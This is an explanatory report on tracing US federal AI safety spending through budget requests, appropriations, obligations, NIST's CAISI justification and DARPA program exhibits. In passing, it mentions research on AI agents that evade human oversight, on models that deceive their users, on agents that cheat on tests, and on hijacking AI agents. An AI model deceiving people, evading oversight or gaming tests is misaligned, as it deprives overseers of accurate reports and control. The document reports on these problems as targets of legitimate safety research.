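# What US budget documents reveal about federal spending on AI safety

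## How federal money is requested, appropriated and spent

AI safety is research and testing that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. The US government pays for some of it, mostly through annual appropriations, which are sums that Congress grants by law, usually for one fiscal year (FY) at a time. A fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year it ends in, so FY2026 began on 1 October 2025. Budget officials call this spending discretionary. It comes from twelve appropriation acts and makes up about a third of federal expenditure, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*; most of the rest is spent under standing laws without a yearly vote.

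No budget table gives a total for AI safety, so anyone who wants one has to assemble it from documents that different people write at different points in a cycle of more than two years. To see how these documents are related, suppose an invented agency, the Bureau of Measurement, wants $26 million for a program called Model Testing, which checks AI systems for dangerous abilities.

### The request

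The Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under appropriations made by law. It gives the President no explicit role in budgeting, so that role comes from statute. *The Executive Budget Process* (Fiorentino and Riccard, 2024), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, which prepares background reports for lawmakers, explains that agencies sent their estimates to Congress individually before 1921. The Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 made the President responsible for a single consolidated proposal.

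Work on the proposal starts about 18 months before the fiscal year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, usually sends agencies its planning guidance in the spring, and they normally return their requests in September, 13 months before the year begins. OMB examiners review each request and OMB tells the agency what it will allow, a step called passback. The agency can appeal. If OMB allows the Bureau $20 million of the $26 million it requested, the Bureau's officials defend $20 million from then on, and the larger figure normally stays inside the executive branch. A few agencies may legally send their own estimates straight to Congress, which lets lawmakers see the difference, but OMB publishes no full list of these agencies.

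The President must submit the budget by the first Monday in February, but the law sets no penalty for lateness, and the FY2027 deadline was missed. On 27 March 2026, the budget office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the government's AI testing center, still listed its FY2027 request as in process with the White House (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). People often confuse fiscal years when discussing budgets because an agency deals with several at once. That March, NIST was waiting for approval to spend its FY2026 money and for its FY2027 request to go out, and its FY2028 request was next.

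The President's budget has several volumes. The Appendix covers the government account by account, and Analytical Perspectives includes some "crosscuts", which are tables of spending on one subject by two or more agencies. Neither volume is much use for studying a small program. The agency's budget justification is more useful, because in it the agency describes its programs, explains the changes it wants and defends the amounts to the appropriations subcommittees. Agencies post their justifications online, and a 2021 law requires publication on USAspending.gov, the government's spending site. Fiorentino and Riccard note that the format varies by agency and subcommittee. One agency might give Model Testing a page with its own budget line, while another might mention the same work in half a sentence about emerging technology.

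### Bills, reports and the enacted act

The House and Senate Appropriations Committees each write their own version of the bills. The basic unit of an appropriation act is the appropriation account, which is equivalent to an unnumbered paragraph of the act and typically covers a number of activities or projects, according to *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. A program, project or activity (PPA) is an element within an account. OMB and agencies identify the PPAs in annual accounts from committee reports and budget justifications (GAO 2005), so whether a piece of work is a PPA depends largely on whether someone chose to write it down as one.

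In the invented case, a paragraph in the House committee's bill grants $390 million to an account named Research and Standards but does not mention Model Testing. A table in the accompanying committee report, which explains the bill, divides the account among its programs and allots $10 million to Model Testing. The Senate committee prefers $18 million for the program. Negotiators settle on $400 million for the account, which goes into the act, and $15 million for the program, which goes into the explanatory statement published alongside it. Aherne (2023) points out in *Appropriations Report Language* that such report language does not bind agencies the way a statute does.

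A single budget table can include both proposed and enacted amounts. A summary table in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) has columns for the FY2026 enacted level, the FY2027 request, the Senate bill, the House bill and the FY2027 enacted level. When the service published the report on 30 April 2026, the last three columns were empty, so the table's only FY2027 figures were proposals that Congress had not enacted.

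### Authorization gives permission, not money

Much of the confusion about what Congress has "provided" for AI comes from authorizations, laws that set up an agency or program and define what it may do. An appropriation supplies budget authority, the legal permission to make commitments that the Treasury will pay. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, stresses that an authorization by itself provides no funding, even when it includes the phrase "authorized to be appropriated" and a dollar amount. That amount is guidance for the appropriators and, under House and Senate rules, something of a ceiling. If Congress had authorized $50 million a year for Model Testing last year, the program would still have no money until Congress appropriated some, and Congress might appropriate only $15 million or nothing.

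Congress also funds some programs whose authorization has lapsed or never existed. It can do this because the requirement that authorization come first is a rule of the House and Senate, not of the Constitution. An authorizing law doesn't have to follow the account structure of the appropriations bills either, and Saturno warns that this can make it hard to compare what Congress authorized with what it appropriated. Authorized amounts therefore don't belong in a total of federal spending.

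### When the act is late

Congress rarely finishes its appropriations acts on time. President Trump signed the FY2026 act covering the Commerce Department and the science agencies on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year it funded. Congress covers such gaps with continuing resolutions (CRs), laws that temporarily fund agencies, generally at the previous year's rate. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* counted 186 CRs between FY1977 and FY2019, with at least one in all but three of those 43 years.

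Besides delaying full-year appropriations, a CR usually restricts new activities. Exceptions, which budget officials call anomalies, must be written into the law. If Model Testing received $9 million last year, it continues at roughly that rate, whatever the President requested. If it is new, it probably cannot start. Most CRs last weeks or months, but Congress can extend one to the end of the fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service has counted 16 measures since FY1977 that did so for at least one of the regular bills. In such a year, a program's enacted level may largely repeat the previous year's, so it is weak evidence of what Congress thought of the new request.

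FY2027 began under a continuing resolution (CR), which the House cleared on 1 September 2026 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*) and which runs to 11 December. As of late November, the House had passed three of the twelve regular bills and the Senate none (Akin, 2026, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*). Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, described another CR as the most likely outcome. FY2026 is therefore the latest year for which Congress has completed the regular bills for NIST and the National Science Foundation. That year ended on 30 September 2026, but agencies can still commit FY2026 money from any account that Congress made available for longer than one year.

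### From the signature to the payment

After the President signs an appropriations act, OMB must apportion the money before a program can use it, releasing the account's funds in portions, often by quarter or by project. If the act is late, OMB must do this within 30 days of enactment. OMB can attach footnotes that withhold money until the agency takes some action. Lawmakers worried that OMB was using these footnotes to pursue presidential policy, so in 2022 Congress required apportionments, including their footnotes, to be published within two business days of approval.

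Next the agency divides its money among programs in a spending plan, which may need clearance. The NIST plan was still under executive branch review when Gates and Szakal gave their presentation, two months after the FY2026 act became law. Spending plans are working papers shared among the agency, OMB and the committees, and the public cannot count on seeing them.

The agency also has some freedom to change course. Moving money between programs within one account is reprogramming, and the law generally permits it unless a statute restricts it, although larger shifts often require notice to Congress. Moving money between accounts is a transfer, which needs specific statutory authority. (The Defense Department uses "reprogramming" for both, which is worth remembering when reading its papers.)

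An agency incurs an obligation when it makes a binding commitment by signing a contract, awarding a grant or hiring somebody. The payment that follows is an outlay. It may come in a later year, since agencies have five fiscal years after an appropriation expires to pay what they properly committed under it. The Treasury then cancels whatever remains. OMB's quarterly budget execution reports and USAspending.gov both give total obligations for each account, and USAspending.gov also lists individual grants and contracts. There is often no official figure for a program, which falls between those two levels.

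### One program, three true figures

Suppose that by the end of the year the Bureau has obligated $12 million of the original $15 million for Model Testing, reprogrammed $1 million to a neighboring program, and left $2 million unobligated. It can carry over the $2 million if Congress made the account available for more than one year. It has paid out $5 million of the $12 million so far.

| Stage | Who writes the document | When it appears | Public? | Model Testing |
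|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's request to OMB | Agency | September, 13 months before the year | Normally not | $26 million |
| President's request, in the budget justification | Agency, under OMB review | From February before the year, often later | Yes | $20 million |
| Committee bills and reports | House and Senate Appropriations Committees | Spring to autumn | Yes | House $10 million, Senate $18 million |
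| Act and explanatory statement | Congress | By 1 October in principle, often months later | Yes | $15 million |
| Spending plan | Agency | Weeks or months after the act | Not reliably | $14 million |
| Obligations | Agency, through OMB and Treasury systems | During and after the year | Yes, by account and by award | $12 million |
| Outlays | Agency and Treasury | During the year and up to five years after the funds expire | Yes, mainly as totals | $5 million so far |

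An official who announces $20 million for Model Testing, a senator who takes credit for $15 million and an auditor who finds $12 million can all be right about the same year. The official is reporting the amount requested, the senator the amount enacted and the auditor the amount obligated. These figures become misleading when someone omits the label, or adds the amount requested at one agency to the amount obligated at another, because that total measures neither requests nor obligations.

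The layout of budget documents makes the mistake easy. The President's Appendix typically shows obligations for the year that has ended, appropriations for the current year and the proposal for the next. Each fiscal year therefore appears in three successive editions, first as a proposal, then as an appropriation and finally as a record of obligations. The record of obligations is the best evidence of what happened, but it is published last.

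### Why a figure for AI safety has to be reconstructed

Agencies are not required to report spending by subject, such as AI safety. They must report it by account and by object class, which sorts spending by what the money buys, such as salaries or equipment. The law also requires the President's budget to state budget authority by agency mission. GAO finds that the statute does not define this term and that it is generally understood as the purpose of an agency's programs. A test of the same AI system could therefore count toward industrial standards at one agency and national defense at another. PPAs correspond more closely to actual work, but they follow each agency's own organization. Federal Spending Transparency's *Element: Program Activity* describes how some of the smaller units, called program activities, disappear from one year to the next while others merge or are added.

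OMB could in theory solve the problem with a crosscut, by instructing every agency to report its AI safety spending under a common definition, but no required category is called "AI safety". The budget justification describes the work in the most detail, but its amounts for the coming year are only proposals. Obligation reports record actual commitments, but mostly by account, and one account may cover hundreds of projects. Most of the work of making an estimate is matching the descriptions in the justification to the amounts in the obligation reports.

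The estimator also has to decide what counts as AI safety. A narrow definition covers work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI, such as testing whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or research on keeping control of AI agents that try to evade human oversight. A broad definition adds research on making any AI system robust, secure, explainable and trustworthy, even when the potential harm is modest. Examples include a project to stop altered road signs from fooling a car's camera, or software that shows a doctor why a diagnostic program flagged a scan.

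Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, is hard to classify. A grant to study the inner workings of large language models clearly meets the broad definition because it concerns explanation. Some would also include it in the narrow count, because examining a model's internals may be the only way to catch one that deceives its users. Others would object that most such grants fund basic computer science, and that a possible use in preventing disaster is not the same as an aim. The second view suits budget work better, since a reader can check a stated aim but can only guess at a possible use. Under that rule, the grant enters the narrow count only if the agency's own description gives preventing serious harm as a purpose.

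## The NIST budget justification and the AI safety institute

NIST is a good place to learn how to read a budget justification, because its justification describes the government's AI testing center at some length and puts an amount on it. The center has had two names. Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in October 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress*, its mission was to build the science needed for the safe development and use of trustworthy AI. In February 2024 it launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, civil society groups and other organizations. (The submission tells this history in a passage on diversity and the discriminatory effects of AI, not in its summary of NIST's AI work, so it is easy to miss.)

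In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. In a presentation on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the center's focus areas without mentioning "safety". They were the spread of AI through the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, and the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries.

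The institute's testing has changed less than its name. In 2024 NIST wanted the institute to evaluate dangerous capabilities in AI systems. CAISI now tests models for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyber, chemical or biological attack, and it measures how easily an attacker can hijack an AI agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf. It has also published research on how agents cheat on tests. Anyone who searches budget documents only for "AI safety" will miss this work.

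### From the account to the AI line

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* consists mostly of standard exhibits, which appear in much the same order every year. The quickest place to start is the list of program increases, decreases and terminations near the front. The FY2027 list has only one increase for the entire agency, $16.053 million and 34 positions for artificial intelligence. NIST also proposes $851.0 million in decreases, most of which would end one-time projects that Congress had directed, and the termination of a $175.4 million program for small manufacturers. Each proposed program change gets its own page of explanation, which is largely why the submission describes CAISI, the part of NIST that would grow.

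A few pages later, the control table breaks every NIST account down into programs and lines. AI funding appears three levels below the agency total.

| Level | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, all accounts | $1,847.1 million | $853.9 million |
| Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) | $1,249.2 million | $729.2 million |
| Critical and Emerging Technology program | $203.4 million | $173.0 million |
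| Artificial Intelligence line | $56.0 million | $73.0 million |
| CAISI (in the text, not in the table) | $11 million | $27 million |

The STRS account pays for NIST's laboratories. Its FY2026 total includes $405.3 million for projects that Congress directed, most of which passes through NIST to others. The AI line was 6.6 percent of the remaining $843.9 million. The request would raise that share to 10 percent, because AI funding would grow while funding for the other laboratory work fell. Quantum science and biotechnology, the other two lines in the same program, would lose 32 and 35 percent of their base, respectively.

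Congress enacted the account total, and the $56.0 million that the control table labels "enacted" for AI appears to be NIST's own division of that total. The submission shows that the FY2026 budget structure had no AI line, and NIST introduced the headings used in the table a year later. The figure is still the best available for what NIST assigned to AI, but it differs slightly from Congress's directives for FY2026, which use $55 million and $10 million.

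The same line was $51.0 million in FY2025, so it grew by $5 million in FY2026, while the total for the laboratories fell by about $13 million. The technology program's table lists obligations, labeled "Obl.", directly under each year's appropriation. It is easy to copy the wrong row, and for AI the two amounts differ widely.

### How $56 million becomes $73 million

The control table shows two steps between the FY2026 amount and the FY2027 request. NIST first adds $947,000 to the AI line for "adjustments to base", which are changes in the cost of doing the same work, bringing the base to $56.947 million. It then adds the $16.053 million program increase, for a total of exactly $73.0 million.

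Across the STRS account, the adjustments total $14.267 million. The largest are for the Commerce Department's central services ($5.6 million), health insurance ($3.9 million) and general price increases ($3.7 million). Lower retirement contributions offset some of the cost. NIST seems to have spread the total by formula, because every research line, from AI to fire research, receives an adjustment of about 1.69 percent. The $947,000 is therefore a share of the laboratories' rising costs and doesn't measure what AI work in particular will cost.

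This two-step method is common in federal budgeting, so NIST's AI request can correctly be described as either $17.0 million above the enacted amount or $16.053 million above the base. If a program's funding rises above the enacted amount only enough to keep up with prices, budget officials record no program change.

### CAISI's $11 million base and the disputed total

CAISI has no row in the control table or in the table for its program, and it is not in the organization charts at the front of the submission. The submission gives the center's existing budget in only one sentence, in the text justifying the AI increase. NIST states there that the requested $16 million would be added to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million.

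In slides dated 16 June 2026, Gates and Szakal gave a different total. They put the AI increase at $17.0 million and said CAISI would grow from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. Nothing suggests that NIST had raised its request in the meantime, since the slides give the same $729.2 million for the STRS account. The totals differ because the submission adds $16.053 million, the change from the inflation-adjusted base, while the slides add $17.0 million, the change from the enacted level.

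For CAISI, $27 million is a better figure to cite than $28 million. The higher figure is not newer; it gives CAISI the entire $1 million inflation adjustment, which is meant to cover rising costs across the AI line. Both figures are consistent with the same total for the line, but they leave different amounts for AI work outside CAISI, which has about $45 million in FY2026. If CAISI received $28 million, the other work would stay at $45 million and have to absorb its own cost increases. If CAISI received $27 million, the other work would have $46 million. A proportional share of the adjustment, about $186,000, would bring CAISI's total to $27.2 million.

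On the same page of the submission, NIST splits the increase into $11 million for rapid testing of AI systems and $5 million for research and published evaluations. CAISI's existing base is also $11 million, so a quotation about "$11 million for CAISI" could refer to either the center's existing funding or part of the requested increase.

### What the increase would pay for

The $11 million for rapid testing would pay for examining American and foreign AI systems as they appear, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The text mentions cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats. NIST says the $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of frontier models, the most advanced systems, and for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". CAISI has already published an evaluation of how models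 from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeat government narratives. Some of the $5 million could therefore pay for tests of political content, which could affect how much of the increase to count as safety spending.

NIST also lists the 34 jobs that it wants to create. They include:

- five AI research scientists and five AI evaluations scientists
- four research engineers or scientists
- three computer scientists and three IT specialists
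- two "senior cyber offense specialists"
- two data scientists, two physical scientists and two members of technical staff
- one AI standards architect
- five managers, analysts and support staff

All but the three support jobs have annual salaries of $143,913 or $169,279. Salaries for the full group would total $4.9 million a year, but the request includes only $3.7 million because NIST assumes that hiring will take time and deducts a quarter of the cost. Budget officials call this deduction lapse. For the same reason, the 34 positions count as only 25 full-time equivalents (FTEs), each equal to one person working full time for a year. In later years, the same jobs would need about $1.2 million more in salaries than the FY2027 request provides.

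Salaries and benefits together account for $5.1 million, or about a third of the increase. The rest is mostly purchases:

| Type of cost | Amount in the AI increase |
|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $5.1 million |
| Research and development contracts | $3.0 million |
| Other services, including equipment maintenance | $3.0 million |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | $1.9 million |
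| Equipment | $1.8 million |
| Grants | $0.8 million |
| Travel, supplies and other items | $0.4 million |

This list has no separate category for computing power. Testing a frontier model can require a lot of it, and NIST could buy it as a service or as equipment, so the table does not show how much testing capacity the money would provide.

The submission does include a target for output. NIST would publish the following number of rapid testing and evaluation reports on frontier models each year:

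| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Without it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

That is 54 reports over five years instead of 23. The increase would multiply CAISI's budget by about 2.5 and its yearly reports by 2 to 2.5, so NIST appears to expect output to grow roughly in line with funding. Dividing $16 million by the four extra reports in 2027, which gives $4 million each, would be a poor measure of cost because CAISI also writes guidelines, builds testing software and gives security agencies findings that may never be published. The target also counts a short report on one model the same as a long study of several.

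The $16 million remains a proposal. The House markup that Gates and Szakal summarized gives a single figure for NIST's laboratories, with no separate amount for AI. That figure, $725.4 million, is slightly below the $729.2 million the administration requested, and it could include the full increase for CAISI or none of it.

### What the tables conceal

The table of costs for the AI increase also has columns for FY2025, FY2026 and the FY2027 base. These columns do not show the history of NIST's AI spending, although the page is headed "Artificial Intelligence". The FY2027 base column lists $60.4 million in staff pay and $41.0 million in grants, while the total base for NIST's AI line is only $56.9 million.

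Those columns cover the whole Critical and Emerging Technology program, including quantum science and biotechnology. NIST prints the same columns in the tables for the quantum and biotechnology cuts, and only the last column, the proposed change, is specific to the subject in the heading. The FY2027 estimates are also misleading, because each table applies only its own change to the program's $206.9 million base. The estimate is $222.9 million in the AI table, $177.4 million in the quantum table and $186.5 million in the biotechnology table. Applying all three changes gives $173.0 million, the actual request.

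This layout shows how NIST would spend CAISI's next $16 million but not how it spends the current $11 million. The AI line has 93 positions in FY2026, and the submission does not assign any of them to CAISI. The line averages about $600,000 per position, including contracts, equipment and other costs. At that average, CAISI's $11 million would support about 18 positions. This estimate is rough because a center that runs large models might spend far more on computing per person than an office that drafts standards, and it may also use contractors or staff on loan.

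It is even less clear what the other $45 million in the AI line pays for. In its March presentation, NIST showed CAISI beside two other AI efforts. One is in the Information Technology Laboratory, which works on measuring trustworthiness, evaluates systems that generate text and images, and helps write technical standards. The other, called Enterprise AI, helps NIST's own employees use AI in their research and office work. The presentation gives no budget for any of the three, and the submission does not explain which of these activities the AI line funds. A broad estimate of safety spending would probably include much of the laboratory's work on trustworthiness but would have to leave out staff training and meeting transcription. There is no published way to separate the amounts.

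NIST also does AI work outside the AI line. Its cybersecurity and privacy line, with $88.0 million in FY2026, probably funds guidance on protecting AI systems from attack, and its biotechnology program applies AI to biological research. NIST's total spending on AI may therefore exceed the $56.0 million, which is the only amount it labels as AI spending.

Other organizations bear some of the cost of CAISI's testing too. The center leads a task force on AI and national security whose members include the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and Defense (which the presentation calls the Department of War), the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. If these agencies pay their own experts, as is usual, that spending is in their budgets. CAISI also has agreements with AI companies for access to models before and after release, and with outside groups for private tests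 and data. This access is valuable but would not appear in an appropriation.

### Three requests in two formats

The FY2025 request was much larger than the one for FY2027. NIST asked for an additional $47.7 million on top of a $35.0 million base, bringing the total to $82.7 million, and for an increase in AI positions from 28 to 72. It tied the increase to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The proposal had two parts. The first was the AI Safety Institute, which would develop guidelines, tools and tests for dangerous capabilities, and support work on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and watermarks for AI-generated content. The second was AI research, standards and testing in the rest of NIST.

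NIST gave no separate amount for either part. The institute was to receive some, but not all, of the $47.7 million that the administration requested. The two requests can be compared only for AI at NIST as a whole.

| | FY2025 submission | FY2026 submission | FY2027 submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name used | US AI Safety Institute | Neither name | CAISI |
| AI base | $35.0 million | Not stated | $56.9 million |
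| Requested AI increase | $47.7 million | None | $16.1 million |
| Total AI request | $82.7 million | Not stated | $73.0 million |
| Amount for the institute or center | Not stated | Not stated | $27 million |
| New AI positions | 44 | None | 34 |
| Measure of output | Benchmarks evaluated on new testbeds | None for AI | Published reports on frontier models |

The two requests also divided the proposed spending differently. In FY2025, research contracts and grants made up $27.5 million of the increase, or 58 percent, and pay and benefits only 12 percent. In FY2027, contracts and grants make up 24 percent and pay and benefits 32 percent. The earlier plan would have sent most of the new money to outside researchers, while the later one would build up a testing staff inside the government. The job lists show a similar shift. NIST requested ten social scientists in FY2025, but in FY2027 it requests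 none and includes the two specialists in cyber offense.

The STRS account did not receive the FY2025 increase. Congress funded that year with a full-year continuing resolution that gave STRS $857.2 million, the same as its FY2024 amount excluding congressionally directed projects. NIST could still move money to AI from other laboratory work within that total.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* gives no figure for AI funding, and none can be worked out from it. It has a short paragraph on AI, covering measurements, standards and American dominance in the technology, and mentions neither AISI nor CAISI. NIST proposed to cut its laboratory programs by $125.5 million and 556 positions from the FY2024 level, and said the cuts would let it focus on priorities such as AI.

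A change of administration may explain some of this omission, but the budget format also explains a good deal of it. NIST then grouped most laboratory work under one heading, "Laboratory Programs", with a budget of several hundred million dollars, and AI had no permanent line. The FY2025 submission showed the $35.0 million base only because NIST wanted an increase and had to explain what it was increasing. The FY2026 submission included no increases, so it had no page explaining the base. It was also shorter and left out the detailed tables of jobs and costs for the STRS account.

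The FY2027 submission replaced the old headings with subject-based ones, which gave AI its own line. NIST included a crosswalk, a table meant to connect the old budget structure to the new one, but it is of little use for AI. It has no row for AI, and although it shows that NIST split Laboratory Programs among the new headings, it doesn't give the amount that went to each. Its two halves list different totals for the same account, $730.695 million and $730.659 million, which looks like a typing error. It also lists the technology program at $171.3 million, while every other table that covers the full request has $173.0 million.

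For this reason, it is risky to treat the $35.0 million in the older submission and the $51.0 million that the new one reports for FY2025 as a single series. Both figures cover roughly the same period, but the number of positions rises from 28 to 81, and funding per position falls by about half, from $1.25 million to $630,000. The new line probably includes staff and projects that NIST had previously counted elsewhere, although Congress or NIST may instead have shifted money to AI after NIST wrote the first document, which used a temporary FY2024 funding level as its starting point. A chart connecting the two figures would show a 46 percent rise in AI funding, but nobody outside NIST could tell how much of it was actual growth.

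The figures for FY2025 ($51.0 million), FY2026 ($56.0 million) and the FY2027 request ($73.0 million) share a format, so we can compare them with some confidence. For CAISI, we have only the $11 million base and the proposed increase. Because the FY2026 submission contains no request for the center, we cannot say whether Congress gave it more or less than the administration wanted that year.

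## DARPA's program descriptions and their funding tables

NIST's budget has a line for AI but no row for the center that tests AI systems. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, has no line for AI as a whole or for AI safety. But its budget justification covers individual research programs and describes the goals of each, so readers can often match a particular piece of AI work to an amount.

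DARPA's programs usually last a few years. Several recent ones aim to make AI systems harder to deceive or easier to trust. They are small compared with the agency's total request for FY2027, which DARPA puts at $5.039 billion. Funding for one of them, ANSR, peaked at $19 million a year.

### How the book is built

DARPA's research money comes from an appropriations account called Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-Wide, which also funds the Missile Defense Agency and other organizations. The table of volumes in the Defense Logistics Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025) lists five volumes for the account's FY2026 justification, the first of which is DARPA's.

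The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, requests money within the account by program element, a numbered unit that usually contains many programs. It lists all the elements and their amounts in the R-1. In the FY2027 edition, the department requests $156.2 billion for the account, split between columns of $55.7 billion and $100.5 billion. It split its FY2026 request in the same way, into $33.9 billion and $8.9 billion. Anyone who copies an element's amount from an R-1 has to check whether it comes from one of these two columns or from the total.

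A program element's number shows the type of research and the agency. In 0602303E, which was DARPA's element for information and communications technology, "06" marks research and development, "02" marks applied research and the final "E" marks DARPA. Numbers starting with 0601 are for basic research, and those starting with 0603 are for advanced technology development, which is closer to a working prototype. DARPA has AI work in all three groups, so a search has to cover them all.

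The book then divides each element into projects and each project into programs. This is the path to ANSR in the FY2026 request:

| Level | Example | What DARPA provides |
|---|---|---|
| Program element | 0602025E, Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics | Exhibit R-2, with the element's mission, its total and an amount for each project |
| Project | MSL-05, Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis | Exhibit R-2A, with the project's purpose and its programs |
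| Program | ANSR | A paragraph on the aim, recent and planned work, and an amount for each year |

Some research on trustworthy AI is in a budget element named after supply chains, where few people would look for it. HigherGov's *Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics*, a summary by a commercial site that tracks federal budgets and contracts, shows that the element also includes solid rocket motors, quantum sensors and tactical clocks. Its AI project covers money laundering analysis and supply chain forecasting as well as AI reliability.

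Each R-2 exhibit covers seven years. DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), the exhibit for basic research in the FY2020 budget, has columns for FY2018, FY2019 and the FY2020 request, followed by plans for FY2021 through FY2024. The plans for later years are broken down only by project, and the entries for individual programs normally show only the first three years. DARPA entered dashes in the columns for the cost to complete the work and its total cost. To find a program's lifetime cost, a reader has to add up amounts from several budget books.

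Congress mostly deals with larger units than these. The explanatory statement for the FY2026 defense act, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, defines a program, project or activity by reference to the R-1 and committee reports. Unless a committee names an AI program, Congress generally controls spending at the level of the program element, two levels above ANSR.

### The programs that concern AI robustness and assurance

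DARPA (2019) introduced one of the earlier programs, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), with the example of an altered stop sign. A person would still recognize the sign, but a self-driving car's machine-learning system mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Existing defenses worked only against attacks that their designers had specified in advance, and GARD was meant to produce a new generation of defenses. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that, according to the justification books, the program was scheduled to wind down in FY2024 and pass its work to other parts of the Defense Department. By then, some of GARD's tools had gone to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes the use of AI across the department.

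The Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) program concerns how AI systems are built. Most current systems are neural, meaning they learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. Older, symbolic systems reasoned from explicit rules. According to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), DARPA hypothesizes that a system closely combining the two would cope better with situations unlike its training data and would supply evidence that it could be relied on. The stated reason for the program, on DARPA's program page *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, is that military operators need confidence that autonomous systems "will operate safely and perform as intended."

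Two newer programs are closer to evaluation. Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, which would be stronger evidence than a good score on a set of test questions. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) invited proposals in March 2025 for a program on security testing of AI that the military uses in combat.

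The latest program, AI Forge, would pay universities for short research projects. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), issued in June, is a request for information, which an agency uses to ask what researchers could offer before it commits any money. Govly's listing of the notice, *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026), includes interpretability, control and resistance to deliberate attack among the topics. Projects would last up to a year and receive between $750,000 and $3 million each.

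| Program | Stated aim | Program element | Funding information | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | Defend machine-learning models against deceptive inputs | Probably 0602303E | Wind-down planned for FY2024 | Broad |
| ANSR | Combine learning with symbolic reasoning to make systems robust and assured | 0602025E from FY2026 | $9.62 million in FY2023, $14 million in FY2024, $19 million in FY2025, $4 million requested for FY2026 | Broad |
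| AIQ | Guarantee AI capabilities mathematically | Probably 0602025E | Contract awarded in May 2025 | Broad |
| SABER | Test the security of battlefield AI | Probably 0602025E | Proposals invited in March 2025 | Broad |
| AI Forge | Fund university research on interpretability, control and robustness | Not yet assigned in the notice | $750,000 to $3 million per project, proposed | Broad, possibly narrow |

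The placement of AIQ and SABER is an inference from HigherGov's summary of the AI project in 0602025E, which mentions work on "AI robustness and quantification", a phrase that matches the two programs' names. Such summaries omit the amounts, so yearly figures for GARD, AIQ or SABER have to come from the program entries in DARPA's own budget books. ANSR's figures alone give a minimum for DARPA's spending on AI robustness, and the total is probably well above it.

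None of the first four programs clearly aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, as the narrow definition requires. GARD comes close in its wording, since DARPA called attacks on machine learning an "acute safety challenge" and warned of disastrous outcomes. But DARPA's example of harm is a car crash caused by a fooled camera, and the program would have been just as useful for quite simple AI.

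ANSR and SABER fit better in the broad count, though there is a reasonable case for counting them as narrow. An autonomous weapon that misreads a situation could kill many people, and few would deny that this is serious harm. But almost any effort to make military equipment reliable would qualify on those grounds. DARPA's stated aim for ANSR is that operators should be able to trust a system on a mission, and the same aim would apply to a radar or a guidance computer. Someone who studies autonomous weapons in particular might well count both programs as narrow.

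AI Forge is harder to classify. "Control" could refer to controlling AI agents that evade human oversight, which fits the narrow definition, or, in a military document, to ordinary command of a machine. The list of topics does not show which meaning DARPA intends, and the projects it eventually funds may differ from the list. This notice also does not justify including AI Forge in a total for FY2026, because a request for information commits no money.

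### One AI project in successive books

ANSR and the programs listed near it belong to a project that DARPA has funded for years under different names and numbers. The project's history shows that a single budget book reveals little about what DARPA ends up spending.

In the FY2019 book, the project was IT-04, Language Understanding and Symbiotic Automation, in element 0602303E. A year later DARPA had kept the number and changed the title to Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis. The two books give these amounts for the same fiscal years, in millions of dollars:

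| Fiscal year | FY2019 book | FY2020 book | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 82.1 | 69.2 | −16% |
| 2019 | 80.1 (request) | 96.9 | +21% |
| 2020 | 90.8 (plan) | 161.2 (request) | +77% |
| 2021 | 81.9 (plan) | 166.9 (plan) | +104% |
| 2022 | 89.9 (plan) | 170.3 (plan) | +89% |
| 2023 | 89.9 (plan) | 181.9 (plan) | +102% |

In *Information & Communications Technology* (2017), the exhibit for the FY2018 budget, DARPA requested $392.784 million for the whole element. The following year, DARPA listed three projects in the element, and their FY2018 amounts add up to exactly the same total. The FY2018 column therefore repeated the request rather than recording what happened. Congress did not finish the FY2018 appropriations until March 2018, after DARPA had prepared the book, so there was no enacted amount to print.

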